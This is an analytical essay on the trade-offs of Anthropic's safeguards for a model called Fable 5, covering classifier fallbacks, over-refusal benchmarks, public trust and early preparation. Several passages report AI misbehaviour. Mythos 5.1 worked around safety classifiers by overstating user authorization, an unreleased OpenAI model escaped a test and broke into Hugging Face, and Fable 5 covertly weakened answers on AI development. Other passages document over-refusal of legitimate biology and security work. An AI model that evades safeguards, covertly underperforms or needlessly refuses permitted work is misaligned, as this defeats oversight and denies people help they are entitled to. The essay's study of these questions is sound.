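On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules for what to block and allow, to describe harmless uses in much more detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, Anthropic produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now usually explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work.

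After the revision, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. The revision therefore helped patients, students and clinicians much more than it helped the researchers whose work Anthropic cites as the main benefit of AI in biology.

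Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, the company applied it to all biology-related fallbacks. If that is right, and the new classifier still catches what it should, about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were on requests that Anthropic no longer saw a need to block. But *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next model, applies the figure only to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If so, it does not show what share of the original fallbacks were mistakes.

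In June, Anthropic trained a new cybersecurity classifier to stop the bypass that had led to the export controls, and warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1, released on September 1, and told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

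Some of that 60% reduction came from Anthropic allowing more uses, rather than from the classifier getting better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Fable 5.1 may search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Fable 5.1 still sends several kinds of work to an Opus model: writing exploits, searching compiled programs for flaws, and penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission.

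The published figures count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% | Sessions with a fallback on any topic, at the June launch |
| About 8% | Tasks in Artificial Analysis's index on which Fable 5 fell back |
| About 85% fewer | Biology-related fallbacks after the August revision |
| About 60% fewer | Cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1 |

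None of them gives the share of biology questions that Fable 5 blocked, either before or after August.

### A dangerous model and mostly harmless questions

The first premise, that the model adds little danger, is hard to defend for Fable 5 as a whole. Anthropic reported in the system card that Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a test of virology problems that include images, while expert virologists averaged 0.221. Several of the specialists who probed the model for dangerous abilities said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant. Anthropic also had five three-person teams use the model to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The non-experts found it considerably helpful at most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

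Most of the questions people ask about biology are harmless, even when the model answering them is not. A model that could help someone modify a virus adds no danger when it explains a cholesterol reading. Fable 5 is a poor example of needless caution about a harmless model, because the fault lay in its safeguard, which could not tell the dangerous part of biology from the rest.

Anthropic should have removed the block if the model was harmless, but it probably was not, so the company needed a more precise block instead. The August revision still blocked the questions that worried Anthropic most, so it was not an admission that the model had been safe all along.

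### How much benefit a block removes

When a safeguard blocks a request, the user's loss is the difference in value between the answer the model would have given and the best answer available elsewhere. This loss is the counterpart of marginal risk. If another model answers just as well, the user loses only some time.

Anthropic's benchmark results come close to a controlled test of that difference, though for coding rather than medicine. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 completed 60.9% of tasks and Fable 5.1 completed 55.8%. Some of the gap may be chance, but if the safeguards explain all of it, Fable 5.1 completed about one task in twenty fewer because of them, even though a weaker model took over the blocked tasks.

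There is plenty of evidence that the models are capable in biology, but much less about what scientists achieve with them that they couldn't otherwise. Anthropic says its protein specialists sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. When its scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. The blinding makes the second result more convincing, but a hypothesis that scientists prefer may still be wrong.

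The most concrete evidence comes from laboratory tests of proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets, a first step in developing many drugs. Two outside organizations tested the designs, and nearly half worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic says is typical. On three targets, the designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in earlier design competitions. Fable 5.1 blocks this work, so the result suggests a real loss to researchers who cannot use Mythos 5.1. It does not show how well the same designers would have done with Opus 5 and the same software.

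Measuring benefit requires a comparison group, just as measuring uplift does. The crop-disease exercise with Mythos 5 had none, so the apparent time savings are only the graders' estimate. Anthropic's trial on chemical weapons had one, so the company measured the model's contribution to harm more carefully than its contribution to medicine. That is understandable before a release, but it makes the harms and benefits hard to compare.

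Some results do come from working laboratories. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated laboratory run by OpenAI's GPT-5 that cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by 40% after testing more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. But the 40% alone does not show how much of the saving came from the language model and how much from being able to run so many experiments.

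The loss from a block can also grow as the model improves, even if the safeguard stays the same. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific computing, Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%, so a user whom Fable 5 passed to Opus 5 may have lost nothing on such tasks. Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. If the gap is similar on blocked biology tasks, researchers now lose far more from the same fallback than they did in August.

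### A fallback loses less than a refusal

Anthropic defends the arrangement partly by arguing that an answer from Opus is much better than no answer. Its virology test supports this. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, below Mythos 5's 0.56 but more than twice the experts' average. Someone with a virology question got a somewhat worse answer from a model that would have been among the best available a few months earlier.

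But an attacker gets the same answer. Opus models have their own classifiers against weapons-related questions, but when they do answer, the fallback protects only to the extent that Fable 5 would have answered better. Where Opus is nearly as good, the fallback has little effect on honest users or attackers. A larger gap between the models makes the fallback more protective, but it also leaves honest users with worse answers than Fable 5 would have given.

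Software developers who reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface received a refusal by default and had to set up the fallback themselves. This matters most for automated research, where a program passes work through many steps. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at one step stops the whole process rather than making the result slightly worse. They cite an earlier benchmark of automated protein design on which three of six frontier models refused every task.

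### Measuring refusals of harmless requests

Researchers were measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, well before Fable 5. XSTest, an early benchmark, used 250 safe prompts that looked unsafe. On OR-Bench, which tested 32 models with 80,000 prompts, models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests. Neither benchmark could show whether a model was responding to real biological risk or just to biological vocabulary.

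To separate the two, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The benign version involved a human protein, the borderline version involved a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version involved a toxin or an organism under strict controls. The wording otherwise stayed much the same. In May 2026, they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each.

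Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the benign, borderline and dual-use versions combined. Each version makes up a third of the prompts, so refusing every borderline and dual-use prompt would produce a rate of only 66.7%. The model with the highest rate must therefore have refused at least about 84% of the benign prompts to make up the other 27.9 points.

Models that refused more were not reliably better at spotting risk. Youden's J measures this as the share of risky cases a test catches minus the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. A perfect test scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 was stricter than its predecessors, yet it scored 65% lower and was no better at catching dual-use prompts.

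However, the measure classifies prompts by the protein involved, and a request involving a risky protein is not necessarily harmful. One dual-use prompt asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote, so helping with it may be appropriate. Simple refusal counts also miss partial help, and nine models often hedged on dual-use prompts before assisting.

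The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's interface as through others, although with so few models the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 78. Of the refusals through Anthropic's interface, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which suggests they came from a fixed filter rather than a model assessing each request.

Tests of the model alone will miss such a filter. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects through the programming interface, and 0.59% in the Claude app. But it ran those tests without the production classifiers, which caused the trouble that Famulare and others described. The low rates show that the model itself was not overcautious, but reveal almost nothing about what users experienced.

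Classifiers can be more precise than this. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), tested classifiers aimed mainly at chemical weapons, which increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. A successor Anthropic described in January 2026 lowered the refusal rate to 0.05% and used far less computing. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards follow the same approach. A simple probe monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a larger classifier examines only the conversations the probe flags. Since most conversations never reach the larger classifier, running costs are no longer a strong objection to classifiers. The burden on users depends mostly on how much a developer decides to block and how accurately it can separate that material from the rest.

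### Security defenders

People who defend computer systems complain that safeguards interfere with their work because it looks like an attack. To understand malicious software, an analyst has to take it apart and may have to run the exploit. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the security training organization SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 rerouted even routine work on incident response and basic forensics.

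*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes how a model's refusal delayed the response to a security breach. In July an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual commercial model to help investigate, but the model refused, and the staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Bianco, who writes for Cisco's security research group, argues that most organizations could not have switched so easily, while attackers can choose a model that does not refuse.

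The case shows that a refusal can hurt defenders when they most need help, but Bianco gives no figures for how often this happens or how much damage the delay did. The block slows attackers down only if Fable 5 is better than the open models they could use instead, so the argument about attackers depends on Bianco's claim that the gap has mostly closed.

Anthropic has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In a sample of purely defensive coding sessions, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5.

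### Users who move to open models

Users who tire of refusals can switch to another model. Joseph Perla, whose company routes customers' requests to different AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

In September, Constantinides and Quick (2026) tested what a biologist would find after switching. In *Asking open models about molecular biology*, they asked several models why saponin, a soap-like substance, breaks open human cells and works best in very salty solutions. Laboratories use saponin to remove human DNA from patients' samples so that they can look for microbial DNA. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but Opus 5 and all four open-weight models answered.

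Quick, a molecular biologist who had written the question, graded the answers. Opus 5 received 75%. The open models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each received 85% at their highest effort setting, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. At a lower setting, DeepSeek's grade dropped to 60%. The ranking is weak evidence because the test used one prompt and one grader, and DeepSeek's grade alone varied by 25 points. The test does show that a harmless question could trigger the safeguards of a new Claude model while freely available models gave useful answers.

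This makes the refusal less harmful to that user, who lost a little time and no knowledge. But it may harm everyone else. No developer can watch for misuse when people run a model on their own machines, so a safeguard that drives researchers away also shrinks the traffic in which a company might notice something alarming. The block may still protect people, because open models that match Claude on how saponin works may not match it on how to make a pathogen spread, and the saponin question offers no evidence about whether they do.

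### Whether a cheaper safeguard was available

The third premise was that no less restrictive measure would give the same protection. By August 7, Anthropic had a narrower biology classifier, so the launch version would have been needlessly strict from then on. It is harder to tell whether it was needlessly strict in June.

The revision came 59 days after the launch. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5 until the narrower classifier was ready, and the work had taken just as long, everyone would have waited those 59 days. The export controls made Fable 5 unavailable for about 19 of them, so the early release gave users roughly 40 days with the model. Releasing it with the broad block left almost nobody worse off than waiting would have, since biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 during that time either way.

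Besides waiting, Anthropic could have begun describing harmless biology to its classifier in April, when it said it hoped to give the public a model of this class once the safeguards were good enough. The company did move staff to safeguards before the launch, doubling the team working on cybersecurity in the final month. A fair criticism is that it prepared too late for a problem it had seen coming, rather than that it blocked too much at launch.

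There is good evidence that narrower cybersecurity safeguards reduced protection very little. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get Fable 5.1 to complete tasks such as stealing data, giving it up to 400 attempts and feedback whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5 did with stricter safeguards. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known attacks and never got a complete working exploit from that model alone.

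There is less public evidence for biology. Anthropic says it checked that the revised classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no rate. Users can see that the classifier blocks fewer harmless questions, but they have to take the company's word that it does not also miss more harmful ones.

### Whether trained refusals can make a model misbehave

Strictness could also harm users if it changes the model itself. On LessWrong, simeon_c (2026) argued in *Further Meditations on the "Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that" Incident* that refusals can cause a model to act against its own users. A model must withstand skilled, persistent pressure to resist jailbreaks, and simeon_c thinks that training it to do so leaves it with something like paranoia about everything near the forbidden subject. The argument starts from an incident in which AI agents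 would not do what simeon_c's cofounder wanted.

Under the proposed remedy, developers would remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including the classifiers. For biology, they would keep the classifiers but stop training the model to refuse requests. simeon_c concedes that unskilled attackers would benefit but expects defenders to benefit too, and notes that skilled attackers already get around the safeguards.

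The mechanism is plausible, since training a model to do one thing can change how it behaves in situations outside that training. But a single incident cannot show that the refusal training caused the misbehavior, because the same agents might have misbehaved without it. In a loosely related finding from Anthropic's monitoring, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Anthropic found that it was trying to finish the user's task, which fits a model that treats safeguards as obstacles better than one that has become overly suspicious of a subject.

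simeon_c suggests experiments that could settle more of this. In one, researchers would give a model prompts that range from nearly about hacking to clearly unrelated, and check whether misbehavior rises as the prompts get closer. That would not be enough on its own. Tasks close to hacking often give a model more tools and more chances to misuse them, so misbehavior could rise even in a model that had never learned to refuse. A better test, also on the list, would compare versions of a model that have different combinations of trained refusals and outside filters.

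Another proposal, from simeon_c, is for OpenAI and Anthropic to estimate what fraction of recent serious cyberattacks used their models. If closed models were used in more than half, simeon_c would consider it obvious that the cybersecurity safeguards trained into them should be removed. But a high fraction would show only that the safeguards failed to stop those attacks, because the count would not include attacks they prevented.

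## Whether unneeded precaution erodes public trust

Critics argue that strict safeguards can erode public trust as well as deny users answers. If a precaution comes to look unnecessary, they say, people will conclude that whoever called for it was mistaken or self-serving. Fewer people will then listen to the next warning and more will resist the next rule, which could eventually make everyone less safe.

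The argument that unneeded precaution erodes public trust can fail at any step. People may never find out whether the precaution was needed, or they may decide it was a reasonable mistake. They may also stop trusting a company but still believe in the danger. The consequences also depend on who loses trust. A customer who is tired of refusals can switch to another model and still believe the warnings about biological weapons, while an official who stops believing those warnings may block a law.

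### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

The best-known case in AI is GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only a version less than a tenth of the size. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it feared that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, abusive or fake posts, and spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could build their own copy, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

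Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), written the next day, reported that most academic language researchers who reacted were hostile. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be after media attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers thought it a smart precaution. The critics questioned OpenAI's motives before learning whether GPT-2 was dangerous, so their distrust cannot have come from seeing a precaution prove unnecessary.

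OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a full-size copy. It had also found some basis for the fears about fake news. In one group of readers, 72% found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples.

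In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Terrorism researchers had shown that extremists could train the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing it. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. This doesn't prove that the delay was unnecessary, because the public had only the smaller versions while OpenAI was looking for misuse, and the company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

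Jack Clark, who had helped write the announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the decision five years later in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly much later, with far better models, and so far with less effect than he had expected. Probably the most disruptive use, mass-producing low-grade text to make money, was not on the list. Clark thinks the team went wrong by imagining what a group as skilled as itself would do with the model. In practice, misuse spread once simple interfaces let anyone use the technology. He also regrets that OpenAI ran an experiment on fake news but none on impersonation, which made its warnings harder to trust.

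Clark suspects that the slow release backfired. People who disliked OpenAI's break with the norm of open publication set out to correct it, and he thinks there would have been fewer copies if the company had simply published the model. This is a guess, and one of his examples fits it badly. He lists GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, among the systems that the reaction produced. But according to OpenAI's August report, GROVER's makers staged their release too, and held back the largest versions. Hugging Face also chose not to release a large version.

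The precaution won some imitators but also provoked opposition. Clark concluded more broadly that people who expect a catastrophe underestimate how unpopular their proposals are, and create opposition by pressing them. He did not conclude that the warnings were wrong, and he thought significant regulation might still prove necessary. He also stood by the announcement's call for governments to monitor what AI systems can do, since that would be useful however fast the technology advanced.

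### Karnofsky's warning about backlash

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument about companies' own policies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, February 2026). He had led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, so he was defending his own work. He argues that safety advocates should seek the most risk reduction they can get "per unit of business pain". If a policy burdens a company heavily for modest gains in safety, he argues, the employees who carry it out may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. It also takes up the time of the people who care most about safety, and it can turn a wide range of people against safety measures in general.

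Karnofsky is especially doubtful about a company slowing down alone. He describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can't make a good case that its model's risk is low, but can't convince most people that the risk is high either. He expects developers to spend a long time in this zone. He thinks a company that paused there would probably not persuade others to follow, and that most people would see it as "crying wolf".

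There is good evidence of a grey zone in which it is unclear whether a precaution is needed. More than nine months after adopting its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, and despite a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk of weapons misuse was high. This complicates the idea that people lose trust when a precaution proves unnecessary, because the safeguards had not been shown to be either necessary or unnecessary.

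There is less evidence for a backlash. Karnofsky gives no example of a pause that the public dismissed as a false alarm. ASL-3 was a demanding precaution taken on ambiguous evidence. He considers its defenses against jailbreaks a partial success, though he is unsure they deserved so much effort. Those safeguards blocked only a narrow range of questions, and most customers would never have encountered them. People may tolerate an unproven precaution when it barely affects them, but a pause would affect customers and investors far more.

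Karnofsky qualifies his claim by saying the balance might be different if there were broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power. He can also imagine circumstances in which pausing unilaterally would be the best way for a company to sound the alarm, but he does not want a company to commit to that in advance.

### False alarms about the weather

Weather researchers have much more data on what happens after false alarms. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are followed by no confirmed tornado in the warned area. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms, holding other factors constant. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to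 32% higher.

Those are large effects, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored a warning. They also found that longer warning times prevented about as many casualties as false alarms added. Forecasters who issued fewer warnings to reduce false alarms would therefore not reduce casualties overall, because they would also miss more tornadoes.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed people in warned counties within a month of the event and asked what they had done. For each ten-point rise in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken protective action were about 18% lower. Yet residents had little idea how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (very frequent), 65% answered 1 or 2, though in most areas more than half of all warnings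 were false. False alarms that people hadn't noticed seem unlikely to have taught them to ignore warnings, so some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge significant caution.

A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, and the average respondent lived in a county with a false-alarm ratio of nearly 90%. The county's actual ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Lim and colleagues also cite research by Ripberger and others in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered trust in the National Weather Service, so a forecaster, or an AI developer, can also lose credibility by warning too little.

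A survey can't randomly assign people to live with false alarms, but an experiment can simulate this. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) had students play the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 of play money, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer program advised all but one group of students when to salt, and LeClerc made it more cautious for some students than for others. The analysis covered 354 students, including the group that received no advice.

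| Program advises salting when the chance of a freeze is at least | Share of its advice that was a false alarm | Freezes it missed, out of 18 | Average trust (1 to 6) | Influence of advice (1.00 = none) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Students trusted the program somewhat less when it raised more false alarms, and the most cautious version had little influence on them. But they also disregarded the least cautious version, which missed most of the freezes, even though they reported trusting it most. People's reported trust therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they will act on a warning.

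Telling students the odds worked better than adjusting the program's caution. With the threshold at 20%, stating the chance of a freeze raised the influence of the program's advice from 1.11 to 1.20. Raising the threshold to 30% without stating the odds made no significant difference. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), the published version of the experiment, therefore recommends that forecasters include probabilities in their warnings.

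An AI developer could do the same, but it would have to give an estimate. In 2019, OpenAI said it was unsure about GPT-2 but did not say how likely it thought serious misuse was, and critics still accused it of hype. A developer's estimate would also be much less reliable than a weather forecast, which forecasters can check against thousands of past nights.

The comparison with weather is inexact in another way. The students found out whether each warning was right before they received the next one, and they had 60 chances to learn. AI companies issue few warnings about any one danger, and it may take years to find out whether a warning was right. If people do discount the warnings, it is probably because of their opinion of the companies rather than because they have tracked how often the warnings were right.

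The tornado interviews suggest how such opinions could differ. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, the largest group described a warning that was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them spoke of being lied to. Many people seem willing to forgive a false alarm if they think the forecaster had good reason to raise it.

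### When a precaution works

A successful precaution can look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so engineers feared that on January 1, 2000 these programs would treat 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the Y2K problem had been a hoax.

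Countries such as Italy prepared much less for the Y2K bug and also had little trouble, which suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was wasteful. But those countries may have relied less on the affected programs, and they received repaired software from foreign suppliers. Engineers had also found and corrected real errors, which is better evidence of danger than anything that happened on January 1, 2000.

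When people take a precaution and no disaster follows, those who remember the precaution should become only slightly less confident that the danger was real. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that a real danger would cause a disaster 80% of the time without the precaution but only 10% of the time with it. If the precaution is taken and nothing happens, the chance that the danger was real falls from 50% to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). Someone who forgets the precaution will use the 80% figure instead and conclude that the chance was about 17% (0.1 / 0.6).

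Fable 5's biology safeguards pose the same problem. A year without an AI-assisted biological attack would fit either explanation, that the classifiers stopped attackers or that no attacker could have succeeded anyway. Developers can help people tell the difference by publishing what their safeguards catch. The five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic disclosed are evidence of this kind, but finding research that could have supported a weapon falls far short of showing that an attack was prevented.

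### Polls and accidents

American polls suggest that excessive caution about AI has not made the public complacent, since most respondents still want AI to be regulated. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of US adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried that it would go too far. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. Pew also found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025.

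The respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and someone who favors strict rules in a survey may still resent a chatbot that won't discuss a blood test. Most of them have probably never heard of GPT-2's staged release, so the polls don't measure how people respond to a precaution they know about and think unnecessary. They do show that any damage to trust so far has not produced a general demand for less regulation.

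It is not clear that officials have stopped listening to warnings about AI. The export controls of June 2026 went further than Anthropic thought the danger justified, so officials did not dismiss the warning behind them, whatever they thought of earlier ones.

Accidents can destroy trust faster than excessive caution seems to. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and regulators accused Cruise of withholding part of the video. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business 14 months later. Part of the damage came from the apparent concealment rather than the crash, and the business was already losing money heavily. Even so, it is hard to name an AI company that has suffered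 comparable damage from being too careful. Losses from excessive caution may be harder to see, since customers who gradually leave attract little news coverage.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Concealment also caused the strongest reaction to Fable 5's safeguards. The model's 319-page system card disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to some requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would not be notified when this happened, although they were notified when their biology or cybersecurity questions went to a weaker model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

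The backlash began within hours of the release on June 9. By the next day Anthropic had apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. The critics included AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the view of AI safety as "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who had described the reaction to GPT-2 seven years earlier, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging other people's.

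This is direct evidence that a safeguard can lead people to think that those who warn of danger are acting in their own interest. But the strictness of the safeguard does not explain this suspicion. The biology block affected far more people, who complained mainly that it was a nuisance. The limits on AI development affected very few requests, but they were secret and hampered Anthropic's potential competitors. They also came just over a week after the company confidentially filed to go public.

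Secrecy also makes users suspicious of answers that a safeguard didn't affect. A researcher who gets a poor answer about training code can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or a safeguard limited the answer, and may begin to doubt good answers too. Anthropic's correction addresses this problem, though it may cause more false positives while the company refines the classifiers. The correction does not answer Howard's objection, which would apply equally to a visible block.

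### The withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic lost trust among a different group in February 2026 by relaxing a precaution. Many readers took earlier versions of the RSP to mean that the company would stop developing stronger models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version removed that implication, on the grounds that a pause by one company would achieve little while others continued.

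In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger thezvi collected the reactions and concluded that the company now offered only statements of intent. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, said that Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed some of this but agreed that the company and its staff had made the commitments sound much firmer than they were and deserved criticism for it.

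Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision and that its old requirements were distorting the company's work. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. Several of the critics had never believed the promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, said he would have felt betrayed if he had believed it. The episode confirmed some people's distrust and created it in others, and nobody has measured how many were in each group.

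A promise that is too strict to keep can damage trust when the company breaks it. The episode is therefore weaker evidence against the argument that excessive precaution erodes trust than it first appears, even though people were objecting to the loss of a precaution. Habryka and Karnofsky largely agree that such promises can do damage. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wrong to have published it and still accountable for breaking its word. Karnofsky expects that any company with such a commitment would drop it once it became too burdensome, and that people who work on safety would lose credibility as a result. A developer can reduce that risk by promising only what it would still do if the promise became very burdensome, though outsiders then have less to hold it to.

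### How much of the argument rests on AI

It is well documented that precautions in AI draw accusations of hype or self-interest, at least from researchers and commentators. Critics made this accusation within about a day over both GPT-2 and Fable 5's hidden limits, long before anyone could have known whether the precaution was necessary. They were reacting to a break with openness and to who stood to gain.

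There is almost no evidence from AI that unneeded precautions lead people to discount later warnings. Clark's suspicion about the copies of GPT-2 comes closest, and it concerns a few research groups. For the general public, the claim rests on an analogy with weather warnings, where the findings conflict. To test it more directly, researchers could tell a random half of participants about a precaution that a company had taken and later dropped as unnecessary, then show everyone the same new warning and compare how many in each group believed it. They could also vary whether the company had admitted its uncertainty at the time and whether it had profited from the precaution.

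Until someone does this, the risk to credibility is a good reason to make safeguards visible and explain the evidence behind them, but a weak reason to remove a safeguard that might be preventing serious harm. A disaster that the safeguard would have stopped could damage trust in the company more than the safeguard did.

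## The case for preparing before the danger is proved

Fable 5's biology block might have been narrower from the start if Anthropic had begun work on it earlier. The general argument for preparing early is that a model may become dangerous before tests can confirm it, and a good safeguard may take longer to build than the warning time allows. Some harms are also irreversible, so a late safeguard cannot make up for the delay.

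The last premise is weaker for a company that does not release its model's weights. A co-author of a large trial on AI and laboratory skills, writing for METR (2026), argues that such a company can tighten its safeguards when new evidence comes in, so a few months of higher risk may be tolerable unless the stakes are too high.

### Researching, building and switching on

People who call for early action may mean any of three things, which place very different burdens on companies and users. A company can research a safeguard, which takes some salaries and computing time. It can build the safeguard and rehearse its use, which takes many more engineers away from other work but doesn't affect users. Or it can switch the safeguard on, which blocks some answers that users would otherwise receive.

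Suppose a safeguard takes 12 months to build and a company releases a new model every four months. If the model due in month 12 is the first dangerous one, work on the safeguard must begin in month 0, three models ahead. Nobody can test the dangerous model at that point, because it doesn't exist yet. Suppose also that tests need six months after a release to confirm a danger. The company then has three options:

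| What the company does | Starts building | Switches on | Time without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for proof before building | Month 18 | Month 30 | 18 months |
| Builds ahead but waits for proof before switching on | Month 0 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Builds ahead and switches on at release | Month 0 | Month 12 | None |

A company that waits for proof of danger before building a safeguard will release four more models before the safeguard is ready. Building it in advance cuts the unprotected period from 18 months to six without affecting users. Switching it on at release removes the remaining six months, but users then face six months of blocked requests even if the tests find no danger.

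Building ahead matters less for safeguards that can be built quickly. Anthropic produced Fable 5's narrower biology classifier within about two months of the launch. If a safeguard takes two months to build, a company that waited for proof before starting would be unprotected for eight months, and building ahead would only shorten that to six.

### How Anthropic came to switch on ASL-3

Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, about 20 months before it applied them to a model, and its researchers developed the classifiers in the meantime. In February 2025 the company released Claude Sonnet 3.7 without the safeguards because it judged the model to be far enough below the threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some weapons-related tests, so Anthropic decided to have the safeguards ready for its next most advanced model, even if nobody had shown by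 then that the new model needed them.

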